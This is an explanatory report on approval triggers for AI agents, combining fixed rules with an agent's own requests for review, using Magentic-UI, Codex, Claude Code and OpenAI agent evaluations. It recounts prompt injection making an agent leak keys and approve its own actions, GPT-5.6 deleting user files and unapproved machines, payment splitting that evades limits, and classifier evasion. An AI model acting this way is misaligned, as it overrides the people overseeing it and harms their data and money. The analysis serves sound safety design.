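# Approval triggers that combine fixed criteria with an AI agent's own flags

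## What a disjunctive approval trigger is

An approval trigger is the condition under which an AI agent must stop and get permission before it acts. A disjunctive trigger requires approval if the action matches a rule that people wrote in advance, or if the agent itself judges the action consequential and asks. Such triggers appear in a textbook on building agents, a review of the software that surrounds agents, and proposals for governing agents inside companies, usually as a few lines in a longer list of safeguards.

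### Agents, tools and the approval step

An agent here is a large language model that works through tools. The model alone only turns text into text, and the software around it is called the harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) compares the harness to an operating system because it supplies the model with memory, tools and a schedule. In the basic cycle described by *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026), the model receives a view of the current state and picks an action, the harness executes the action through a tool, and the result goes back to the model for the next round.

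When an agent "sends an email", the model produces a structured request and ordinary program code sends the email. The approval step comes between the two, where code can hold the request whatever the model writes about it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) points out that every tool call is implicitly a decision to go ahead rather than ask, so the agent makes this choice even without an approval step.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), holding a request means that the harness suspends the agent, registers the pending action with a higher authority, notifies that authority, and resumes the agent only when an answer arrives. The authority, or reviewer, may be a human, an agent with wider permissions or an external workflow.

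Zhou and colleagues distinguish approval before each potentially consequential action, review of the results afterwards, and an arrangement in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal halts it. Review afterwards takes little effort, but it is little help once a bank transfer has gone through. A disjunctive trigger is one way to define the risk signals. The examples from Zhou and colleagues (sensitive data, irreversible operations, low confidence) already mix properties of the action with the agent's own assessment.

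### Consequential actions, misses and false alarms

An action is consequential if a mistake in it would cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm, so someone should review it beforehand. An $18,000 payment to the right supplier for the right invoice is consequential even though nothing is wrong with it, because the definition depends on the harm a mistake would do.

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files under a user's supervision, uses a more detailed test. A language model decides which actions need the user's approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes the model's instructions, which list four questions. Could the action have real-world effects on the user's safety or security? Could it cause changes that are irreversible or take complex steps to undo? Does it affect data integrity, privacy or significant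 system state? Could it affect other people or outside organisations in any significant way? If the answer to any of them is yes, the action needs approval.

The boundary of the category is still unclear. Mozannar and colleagues watched twelve people use the prototype for tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding items to a shopping cart, while two others preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary. Someone has to decide which actions need approval before anyone can count unnecessary or missed approval requests.

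Given a line between consequential and harmless actions, a check can make two kinds of error. A miss is a consequential action that it lets through without review, and its miss rate is the share of consequential actions that it lets through. A false alarm is a harmless action that it sends to review, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it sends. The two rates are shares of different totals, which matters a good deal when harmless actions are far more common. A miss counts as a miss even if it does no damage, as when the $18,000 goes out unreviewed and happens to be correct.

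### The four outcomes

In a hypothetical example, a small company runs an operations agent that can edit a database, send email, make payments and revoke credentials (the passwords and access keys that let people and programs into the company's systems). The agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are consequential. The company has three fixed criteria, which require approval for payments above $5,000, deletions of database tables, and emails to more than 100 people outside the company. It has no rule about credentials because, when the manager wrote the list, the agent only revoked the credentials of staff who had left.

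Criteria like these are common. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) lists similar ones for a company's agents, covering payments over a threshold, outside recipients who are not on a trusted list, and destructive shell commands (typed computer instructions that delete or overwrite files).

For any action *a*, let R(*a*) be true if at least one fixed criterion matches, and let F(*a*) be true if the agent raises a flag, its own request for approval on the ground that the action is consequential. The disjunctive trigger is then

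A(*a*) = R(*a*) ∨ F(*a*)

where A(*a*) means that the action needs approval and ∨ is the logical "or", which is true if either side is true or both are. Two yes-or-no checks give four possible outcomes.

| Fixed criterion matches | Agent flags | Action in the example | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pay $18,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday | Approval needed |
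| Yes | No | Delete a database table that the agent takes for an unused copy | Approval needed |
| No | Yes | Revoke an access key that, as the agent notices, the nightly payroll program also uses | Approval needed |
| No | No | Correct the postcode in one customer's record | The action runs |

The table deletion shows why people call the fixed criteria a floor. If R(*a*) is true, A(*a*) is true whatever the value of F(*a*), so the agent can add to the review the criteria require but can't reduce it. The company still gets its review even though the agent misjudged the table.

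A request for approval can be a false alarm. The company's monthly rent of $5,400 matches the payment rule, even though it always goes to the same account and the landlord would return a duplicate payment.

Nearly all actions that set off neither check are harmless, like the postcode. But suppose the agent changes a number in a settings table, and that number is the sales-tax rate for every future invoice. The edit deletes nothing, so no criterion matches, and the agent treats it as a routine correction and raises no flag. At the time, the system handles this shared miss exactly as it handles the postcode.

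### A published version of the rule

Roitman states a trigger of this kind explicitly. The agent escalates, that is, hands the decision to a human, if and only if

p_success < τ_conf ∨ action ∈ A_irreversible ∨ cost > B_auto

Here p_success is the estimated probability that the action succeeds and τ_conf is a confidence threshold. A_irreversible is the set of irreversible actions, and B_auto is the amount the agent may spend without asking. Roitman says sending email, deleting files and making purchases should wait for a human's confirmation.

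The budget test is a fixed criterion. The irreversibility test is too, if someone lists the irreversible actions beforehand; if the agent decides case by case what can be undone, the test depends on the agent's judgement. The confidence test is the part of the rule most like a flag, but a flag expresses a judgement about harm, whereas p_success is about whether the action will work, and an action that is likely to work can still be harmful. The operations agent might be unsure which of two cafés the staff would prefer for a team lunch, where a mistake would do little harm, but quite sure that its instructions call for revoking the payroll key. The confidence test alone would send the lunch choice to review and let the agent revoke the key without one.

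The rule is also harder to implement than to state. The same chapter's template for the model's standing instructions tells the model to escalate when its confidence is below a threshold, so that test depends on the model's compliance. The chapter's sample harness gives each tool a yes-or-no approval setting and has no confidence test. Even when a tool is set to require approval, the code holds the request only if the developer has also connected an approval function. Otherwise, the tool runs without approval.

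*Think Before You Act* (2026), which models an agent's self-restraint on human inhibitory control, proposes a similar three-part condition. The agent escalates if a rule categorically prohibits the action, if the action is irreversible, or if its own reasoning leaves it uncertain whether the action is permissible. Uncertainty about permission is closer to a flag than uncertainty about success. However, the agent itself suspends execution and hands over the decision, so bad reasoning could disable the rules as well as the flag. The rules would therefore not be a floor in the strict sense, which requires code outside the model to check them. Any disjunctive trigger would benefit from the proposal's message to the reviewer, which contains the intended action, the rules that set off the escalation and the agent's reasoning. A company that keeps these messages can see which half of the trigger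 fired.

### Conjunction and routing

Replace the "or" with an "and", and the result is a conjunctive trigger, which stops an action only if both checks object:

A(*a*) = R(*a*) ∧ F(*a*)

Under this trigger, an action is stopped only if it matches a criterion and the agent also flags it. The table deletion goes ahead because the agent did not flag it, and the revocation of the payroll key goes ahead because it matched no criterion. Requiring both checks helps cut needless stops, and the two-stage classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has this structure.

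It can be hard to tell from a description which of the two a system uses. Cheng and colleagues classify their rule on destructive shell commands as "Hard + LLM validation", where "hard" means mandatory and LLM stands for large language model. Their sample policy evaluates this rule with "compute_then_llm", which suggests that a mechanical test runs first and a language model then examines the result. The paper does not specify whether the model can clear a command that the test has caught. If it can, the arrangement is conjunctive and the rule guarantees nothing by itself. If the model can only add objections, the rule still applies to every command the test catches.

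Routing is easy to mistake for disjunction because it also uses both rules and a model. In routing, however, the rules determine which actions the model judges.

Magentic-UI's action guard is a good case to work through, because it is partly one and partly the other. As Mozannar and colleagues explain, developers assign every type of action to one of three classes before the system runs. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, go to the user for a yes or no. Actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling a page, run automatically. Actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, go to a language model that acts as judge, and the user sees only those for which the judge demands approval. With J for an objection from the judge, an action needs approval if

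Always ∨ (Maybe ∧ J)

Every action belongs to exactly one class, so this is the same as

(Always ∨ J) ∧ not Never

The part in brackets is a disjunctive trigger. The guard behaves just like one for the "always" and "maybe" classes, but for actions in the "never" class the judge does not run. This seems right for scrolling, since calling a model on every scroll would take time and cost money, and slowness was already the twelve participants' main complaint. But the classes apply to types of action rather than to individual actions. If the operations agent's developers had put "edit a single database field" in the "never" class, the change to the sales-tax rate would go through without review, even where a judge would have stopped it.

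The prototype also has a more purely fixed criterion than the guard. Users can list the websites the agent may visit, and the agent needs their explicit approval to visit any other site.

The judge is also a separate model call, made without the agent that proposes the action. It reads the proposed action and the history so far, answers only yes or no, and is instructed to require approval when unsure. The agents that do the work have no such instruction. Their coordinator can ask the user for clarification, or for help when it is stuck, after trying the other agents. Mozannar and colleagues deliberately kept these interruptions to a minimum. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth for when an interruption is right and settled the wording by trying the system out. The prototype therefore has a second check but no flag from the acting agent. Results about its judge may not carry over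 to such flags, partly because a judge has no task of its own to finish.

### Why people combine the two halves

Rules alone catch only what somebody anticipated and could express in terms a program can test. Cheng and colleagues use deterministic rules for explicitly restricted behaviour and leave ambiguous or situation-dependent actions to a language model. For example, clicking a button can turn a page or confirm a purchase. Similarly, a rule about revocations would not distinguish the payroll key from a departed employee's password. The company could add a criterion that stops every revocation, but this would cause a false alarm each time somebody left. The case for adding a model still rests mostly on argument, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their framework in production or in a comparative test.

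With flags alone, the only safeguard against a mistake is the model making it. An agent that mistakes a live table for an unused copy has no reason to flag the deletion. The problem is worse under prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in a web page or file, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. Mozannar and colleagues ran 24 adversarial scenarios against Magentic-UI in its default configuration, and none succeeded. They then tried a development version with the protections switched off, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Injected text led the agent to send out private access keys and, in another case, to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions. That trial involved no flags, removed several protections at once, and dates from spring 2025, so it gives no rate for current models. It does show that an attacker who controls what an agent does may also control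 what it asks permission for. Roitman calls training a model to refuse harmful requests a "necessary but insufficient defense" against such attacks. Flags have the same weakness because they also depend on the model's training and instructions.

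## The fixed criteria and what they can guarantee

The fixed criteria require approval even when the agent is mistaken, but only for actions that match a rule. How much they guarantee therefore depends on what the rules test and how reliably the system applies them.

### What a rule can test

A program can test the type of action the agent proposes, the object it affects, the amount involved, the context, or whether the action crosses a technical boundary. The company with the operations agent already has one rule about a type of action and two about amounts (the email rule counts recipients). The table adds rules of the other kinds that the company could adopt.

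| What the rule tests | Rule | Consequential action that slips past it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Deleting a database table | Deleting every row and leaving the empty table in place |
| Object | Any change to the payroll table | Revoking the access key that the payroll program uses |
| Amount | A payment above $5,000 | Paying $18,000 in four instalments of $4,500 |
| Context | A payment to a supplier whose bank details changed in the last seven days | Paying the same supplier on the eighth day |
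| Technical boundary | Any connection to a server outside the company's network | Changing the sales-tax rate in the settings table |

A rule about one type of action misses other actions with the same effect. Rules about objects have trouble with dependencies. For example, a rule that protects the payroll table doesn't apply when an agent revokes a key the payroll system needs, even though that also stops employees from being paid.

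Context rules need information from outside the action, here the date the bank details changed. Somebody also has to choose a cut-off, and a patient fraudster can wait until it has passed. OpenAI applies a context rule to its own use of Codex, its coding agent. According to *running codex safely*, the company's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

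A boundary rule doesn't depend on identifying the action, so any program that tries to reach an outside server sets it off, even one nobody had thought of. But the rule doesn't cover anything that happens inside the boundary.

Several rules together catch more than any one of them. The $18,000 payment on the eighth day still matches the amount rule if the agent makes it in a single transfer. But the tax-rate change matches none of the five rules, and it isn't obvious what sixth rule would catch it without also stopping routine edits to settings. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) give a similar case in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how that project works, which a list of forbidden commands can't express.

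### Splitting and cumulative limits

An agent might split a payment without bad intent, for example to settle an invoice when the bank rejects transfers above $4,500. Four emails to 75 people each get past the email rule in the same way.

The payment rule looks at one payment at a time. A cumulative limit keeps a running total. Let *x* be the proposed payment, *U* the sum that the agent has paid the same supplier without review in the last 30 days, and *L* the limit of $5,000. The agent needs approval if

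*U* + *x* > *L*

The first instalment goes through without review because *U* is zero. The second would bring the total to $9,000, so it waits for a reviewer, as do the third and fourth. No supplier can receive more than $5,000 without review in any 30-day period. The window has to roll because a limit that reset on the first of the month would allow $4,500 on 31 May and another $4,500 on 1 June.

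The cumulative limit also creates new false alarms. Suppose the agent places 25 harmless orders a month with an office wholesaler, at $400 each. None of these payments matches the old rule. Under the cumulative limit, the first 12 go through, totaling $4,800, and the other 13 need approval. A reviewer could approve the wholesaler's monthly total in advance, which would replace 13 requests with one, but a mistaken payment to the wholesaler could then also go through unreviewed.

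The agent could still get around a limit per supplier by sending the four instalments to four different accounts. A limit on all payments combined would close that gap, but it causes far more false alarms. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 actions are harmless payments of $200 each, made in one month. A $5,000 limit on the total would let 25 of them run and send 275 to review, adding 2.8 percentage points to the false-alarm rate (275 of the 9,900 harmless actions). Raising the limit to $60,000 removes those alarms, but then four fraudulent instalments can run early in the month, and the rule stops harmless payments at the end of it.

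Whatever the limit, code outside the model has to track the total, and all copies of the agent have to share it. Two copies with separate totals could together pay a supplier $10,000.

### Enforcement and coverage

A vendor who says that nobody can bypass a rule is claiming that the rule fires on every action it describes. This claim about enforcement is easy to mistake for one about coverage, which would mean that the rules describe every consequential action.

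Suppose the company's rules describe 70 of the 100 consequential actions. If the rules always fire, they catch 70. If they fire nine times in ten, they catch 63. Better enforcement can win back those seven, but it does nothing about the 30 that no rule describes. In general, if *c* is the share of consequential actions that the rules describe and *e* is the share of those on which they fire, the miss rate of the fixed criteria is

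1 − *c* × *e*

In practice, criteria that are easier to enforce often cover less. A rule that requires approval for the database command that deletes a table is easy to enforce but narrow. The instruction "ask before doing anything that could damage customer data" covers much more of what a company worries about, but applying it takes something like a language model.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, using public documentation. Of these, 16 let people limit the agent's scope (the directories, interfaces or networks it may use), 15 ask for approval at runtime and 14 have written policies. So fixed criteria are normal, but some are much firmer than others. In five of the 14 policy layers, the policy is text in the model's instructions that the model is supposed to follow, which Wang and colleagues call "no better than asking the agent to promise to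 behave". Other layers rely on a separate program or on the operating system. End users mostly get policies that depend on the model's compliance, because they write their rules in ordinary language, while the firmer kinds require a developer or an administrator.

Coverage can fall even when the rules stay the same. Eleven of the 14 policy layers use static rules, which are set before deployment, and Wang and colleagues observe that such rules become less adequate as the agent gains tools. The company's missing rule on credentials is an example.

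A boundary can have poor coverage too. In July 2025 an agent built by the software company Replit deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. The boundary included the live data, so the agent could delete it without breaching the boundary.

Measurements of coverage are rare. Wang and colleagues cite one for AgentSpec, a language for writing agent rules. A language model writing the rules reached 70.96% recall, which they take to mean that it missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints. This gives some reason to doubt that a list is complete just because it looks thorough, though it doesn't show how well a manager with a list would do.

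### Codex: the sandbox and the protected paths

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can technically do, and the approval policy when Codex must stop and ask. In "read-only" mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In "workspace-write" mode, the default for local work, it can also edit files and run commands in the project directory, without network access. The "danger-full-access" mode removes the restrictions.

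Enforcement is fairly strong because the operating system does it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits apply to every program that the agent's commands start, as well as to Codex's own file operations. Codex also supports rules based on how a command begins, such as requiring approval for any command that starts with "git push", which uploads code to a shared server. A script that does the uploading could start with a different word and avoid that rule, but the sandbox would still stop it because the script would have no network connection.

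The sandbox has had enforcement failures of its own. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that before version 0.150.0 the Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed access to a path when they couldn't determine whether the policy permitted it, and that they now block access in that case.

The .git, .codex and .agents paths in the project directory stay read-only even in "workspace-write". The first holds the project's version history. The second can hold Codex's settings and rules for the project, so an agent that could edit it might loosen its own restrictions. Codex recommends "workspace-write" only for folders under version control and "read-only" for the rest, which makes sense if the aim is to give the agent freedom where people can undo its mistakes.

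Much can still go wrong inside the boundary. Without approval, the agent could overwrite a day's edits that nobody has saved to the version history, or delete a local database that the history never included. According to Vaughan, "workspace-write" also lets the agent read files anywhere on the machine. That matters less while the network is off. But if a user turns on network access without restricting the destinations, the agent could read a private key and send it to a stranger without crossing any boundary, unless the user has separately made the file unreadable.

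Codex also requires approval for an action in a connected app whenever the app labels that action destructive. Even if Codex enforces this rule perfectly, the rule's coverage depends on whoever wrote the labels.

### What "on-request" lets the agent ask

Until August 2026, Codex's strictest approval policy was "untrusted", under which it automatically ran only commands on a list of known-safe reads and asked about the others. This fixed criterion lists what is safe instead of what is dangerous, so a command the developers didn't think of goes to review. Coverage is much better, but there are many more false alarms. Even a safe list needs exceptions, because some Git commands that normally only read can write a file when the user adds an output option. OpenAI required approval for those options.

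Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, reports that version 0.149.0, released on 20 August, removed the policy. When he tried the old setting on the following version, Codex failed to start, although OpenAI's documentation still described the policy. Nothing directly replaces the old combination of automatic edits and required approval for commands not on the safe list. Users can write rules for particular commands, or mark a whole project as untrusted, in which case every command needs approval unless a rule allows it.

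The "never" policy switches off approval requests. This is stricter than it sounds when a sandbox is in place, because an action that would have needed approval to leave the sandbox fails.

The remaining setting, "on-request", is the default. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which covers the option of having a second model answer the requests, gives the same trigger, and actions that stay inside the sandbox continue without that extra review. This trigger is narrower than the setting's name, which suggests that the agent may ask about anything it thinks a person should see. It is also narrower than a comment in the code change that introduced the setting, *Add OnRequest approval_policy*, which reads "The model decides when to escalate".

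Under "on-request", Codex can ask for more access, but OpenAI documents no way for it to request review of an action that the sandbox already permits. Rules on particular commands and labels on app actions can produce further requests, but people wrote those in advance. The agent can presumably still ask the user a question in ordinary text, but no code would stop it from acting before the user answers. It might also get a person to look at a risky edit by asking to run it outside the sandbox, but approval would then give the edit more freedom than it needed. In the notation of the previous section, Codex under "on-request" is closer to R(*a*) alone than to R(*a*) ∨ F(*a*).

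### Rules that always deny

An approval rule lets an action proceed if someone approves it, but Claude Code also has rules that allow no approval. In its auto mode, a separate model called a classifier judges each tool call in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which are categories of action that the company designed the classifier never to approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Users can also add their own rules.

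Unlike approval, denial doesn't depend on how carefully a reviewer reads the request, but its false alarms are more disruptive. If the operations company denied every payment above $5,000, somebody would have to pay the $5,400 rent each month in place of the agent. Denial therefore suits actions that are almost never legitimate. Large payments are usually legitimate, so approval suits them better.

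Hard denies are also enforced less strictly than their name suggests, because a model decides whether an action belongs to the category. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. This figure doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points, and it isn't specific to hard denies. It does show that the classifier isn't guaranteed to follow Anthropic's intended rule of "never approve".

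The model adds coverage. The same upload can be routine or a leak depending on whether the destination is private, and the classifier takes that into account. Codex's "forbidden" rules work the opposite way, and Crosley explains that they block a matching command without asking anyone. They don't need a model to recognise a leak, but someone has to write down the command first. Claude Code uses both methods, since its ordinary permission rules apply before the classifier does, although auto mode sets aside users' broadest allow-rules.

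Auto mode also makes one of the survey's findings outdated. In April 2026 Wang and colleagues found no production system that used a model to check whether actions matched what the user intended. Anthropic says auto mode does this, and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August.

### The GPT-5.6 deletions

In July 2026 several people reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, running in Codex, had deleted their data. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* names two of them. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, said he had lost almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a software developer, said the agent had deleted his entire production database in full-access mode. In Codex, full access combines "danger-full-access", which removes the boundary around the agent, with "never", which lets it act without waiting for approval.

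Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly occurred in full-access mode without a sandbox. The model tried to redefine $HOME, a variable that normally gives the location of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

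A command to delete whatever $HOME points to is routine cleanup if the variable points to a temporary directory and a disaster otherwise. A flag would probably not have helped here, as with the table that the operations agent mistook for an unused copy. The default sandbox would have confined the damage to the project and temporary directories, because the operating system blocks deletions anywhere else, whatever the agent believes it is deleting.

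There are only a few cases, and no count of how many people used full access without trouble. "Most commonly" also means that some deletions may have happened under other settings. A mix-up over the home directory doesn't obviously explain how Lemos lost a production database.

In an earlier case inside OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a user approved deleting three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and deleted workspaces that may have held unsaved work. An approval rule for deletions would have prevented this only if code had limited the user's approval to the three named machines. If the approval is just a sentence in the conversation, what it covers depends on how the model interprets it.

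The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI said the deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode and promised extra safeguards. According to a second-hand account in Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, trained the models further against destructive behaviour, and strengthened the automated checks on high-risk deletion commands. The instruction and the training may make the mistake rarer, but they rely on the model to avoid it. The automated checks could restore part of the fixed criteria if code applies them, but only for the deletions they recognise.

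## The agent's flag and how reliable it is

No fixed criterion covers the payroll key or the sales-tax rate, so a person reviews those actions only if the agent asks. A sensible agent would weigh the likely harm against the disruption of asking somebody.

### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose the agent thinks that an action has a chance *p* of being harmful and that the harm would cost *L*. If it acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the request costs *c* in delay and the reviewer's time. The reviewer stops a harmful action with probability *q*, so an expected loss of *p* × *L* × (1 − *q*) remains. The agent should therefore ask if

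*p* × *L* × *q* > *c*

With *L* = $10,000, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = $2, the agent should ask whenever *p* is above 0.04%, or one in 2,500. At that threshold, nearly all requests are for actions that would have been harmless. Of 5,000 such requests, two are for harmful actions and the reviewer stops one of them, so the company spends $10,000 on requests and avoids one loss of the same amount.

Suppose training has penalised interruptions so heavily that the agent behaves as if each request cost $200. Its threshold for asking rises to 4%. If it puts the chance of harm from revoking the payroll key at 1%, it doesn't ask, even though a request would save $50 on average and really cost $2. Its estimate of the risk may still be accurate. Developers need not intend this penalty, since an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks could learn that asking gets in the way.

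Language models don't literally do this calculation, but it helps separate the reasons a flag might be missing. The agent that mistakes a live table for an unused copy has *p* wrong, and lowering the threshold would hardly help because its estimate of *p* is close to zero. The agent that treats the tax rate as a routine correction probably has *L* wrong. The threshold also depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer stops only one harmful action in a hundred, the threshold rises from 0.04% to 2%, because asking rarely changes anything.

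The calculation also conflicts with the definition of a consequential action, which depends only on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose the agent is 99.99% sure that an $18,000 payment is correct. Asking would save 90 cents on average and cost $2, so the agent should go ahead, even though the payment is consequential. A company that wants to review every such payment has to either tell the agent to ignore its confidence or write a rule.

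### Consequence and unfamiliarity

An agent might flag an action because a mistake would have serious consequences, or because it has never met a situation like this one. Both reasons often apply to the same action, but an agent that used only one of them would miss some actions that the other covers.

Suppose the operations agent emails a price list to 90 trade customers every month. The email rule doesn't apply because it starts at 100 recipients. The mailing is familiar, so an agent that flags only unfamiliar situations would send it without asking. An agent that flags actions based on their possible consequences would ask first, because an error in the list would give 90 customers the wrong prices.

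Suppose a colleague asks the agent to change a setting called "retention_days" from 365 to 30. The setting looks minor, and the agent has no information about the nightly program that deletes every customer record older than the limit. An agent that flags consequences would not flag this change, but one that flags unfamiliar situations would ask first, because it has never changed this setting or seen anyone else change it.

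If the agent has deleted dozens of unused copies before, neither kind of flag would stop it from deleting the live table, because the table would seem both familiar and harmless to it.

Flags for unfamiliarity should become rarer over time, because each approval makes similar situations more familiar. Flags for potential damage shouldn't, because a mistake in the twelfth price list would do as much damage as one in the first.

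### Deferring to a mentor

Most mathematical theory about when an agent should ask for help deals with unfamiliar situations. In this theory, the agent can defer to a mentor, which is a person or trusted program that chooses the action in its place. A reviewer only accepts or rejects what the agent proposes.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with many world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. The agent weights these models by how well they fit its experience, then selects the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total, such as 95%. For each plan, it finds the lowest reward that any selected model predicts, and it prefers the plan for which this reward is highest.

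To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights. Let *X* be the value of letting that mentor act in that world, *Y* the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan, and *Z* a positive random number. The agent defers if

*X* > *Y* + *Z*, or *Y* = 0

Unfamiliarity affects *Y*. In a new situation, the agent has not yet ruled out models in which its plan ends badly, so the worst case is poor and the mentor looks better. As evidence accumulates, the models the agent still considers come to agree with the truth. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring then falls to zero and that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

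Their main safety result is about events that have never happened. For each such event, up to a chosen level of computational complexity, the collection contains a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Experience can't count against this model while the event hasn't happened. As long as the model is among those the agent considers, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers. If the model starts with weight *w*, the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time on its own is at least

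1 − (1 − β) / *w*

If *w* is 1%, setting β at 95% gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Setting β at 99.99% gives 99%.

Nobody has to describe the event beforehand, which is a clear advantage over fixed criteria. But people can't work out *w* for an event they haven't thought of, so it is hard to know how much pessimism is enough. The guarantee also covers only the first occurrence. If a human administrator has already cut off payroll by revoking the wrong key, the theorem no longer protects the company against the agent doing the same. The agent is also a mathematical ideal, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could run it except with a very simple collection of models.

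In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use distance instead of world-models to decide when the agent should ask the mentor. They assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds a risk of catastrophe at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The agent receives a description of each situation, and a standard learning method proposes an action. The agent then finds the nearest past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor; otherwise it acts. It also asks at random from time to time so that it keeps learning.

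This agent never observes how risky its actions are. It would ask just as often if every possible mistake were trivial, so its requests reflect unfamiliarity rather than risk.

Plaut and colleagues prove that asking a mentor for help can't prevent catastrophe in general. If the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right answer, so the agent learns nothing about one region by asking about another. In most regions it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over enough actions a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

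If the mentor's policy belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class, the share of actions on which the agent asks falls to zero, and so does the extra risk compared with the mentor. But the decline can be slow. Over *T* actions, with *n* numbers describing each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). For 10,000 actions, that is about 2,150 questions if *n* is 1 and about 8,000 if *n* is 10. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they aren't forecasts. Still, an agent that needs many numbers to describe its situation may have to ask about most of its actions for a long time.

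The method also needs a good measure of distance. Correcting a postcode and changing the sales-tax rate are both one-field edits to a database. A measure that puts them close together would let the tax-rate change through. Putting them far apart requires knowing what the tax-rate field does, and an agent that knew this could have flagged the change for its consequences.

### How often Operator and ChatGPT agent asked

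OpenAI has tested how often its agents ask before they act. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that a version of Operator, its first browser agent, released in January 2025, made 13 errors on 100 realistic prompts when run without safeguards. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. That 5% rate is high. Even if such a mistake cost only $100, the formula above would set the threshold for asking at 4%.

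OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before finalising actions such as purchases and emails. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. This percentage is called recall, and the remaining 8% is the miss rate.

OpenAI also says that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by approximately 90%. If the agent asks 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are shown to reach that figure. If they caught half, as in the example above, the reduction would be 46%.

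ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with research tools and a terminal, followed in July. The three documents from that year give these recall figures:

| Agent | January 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, based on GPT-4o | 92% | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator, based on o3 | – | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | – | – | 91.0% |

OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for the o3 version when introducing it in May, using the same evaluation as for the earlier model, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported 92.1% in July. The GPT-4o version also scored lower in July, so a change in the test or its grading seems more likely than a change in the o3 model. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since sampling error on 607 tasks is about two percentage points either way. For the same reason, the July figures don't show that any of the three agents is better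 than the others.

OpenAI calls the 91.0% an underestimate because "a large fraction of the failures are false negatives". This seems to mean that the test often recorded a failure when the agent had behaved correctly. If half of the recorded failures were mistakes like this, the true recall would be 95.5%, but OpenAI doesn't say how large the fraction is.

The results were much better for three critical kinds of action. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 100.0% of changes to permissions (such as who can open a shared document), 99.9% of high-stakes communications and 100.0% of financial transactions. OpenAI wanted the agent to refuse some other high-stakes financial tasks altogether, such as transfers between accounts, but in a separate test of these it refused only 89.0% of the time.

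The results table doesn't include a false-alarm rate. An agent that asked for confirmation before every click would score 100% on recall but be useless. OpenAI did measure the corresponding error for refusals, reporting in May that the o3 version of Operator wrongly refused 13% of the time on its test of harmful tasks, down from 30%. Without a similar figure for confirmations, recall alone doesn't show whether two agents with the same score are equally good at distinguishing consequential actions from harmless ones.

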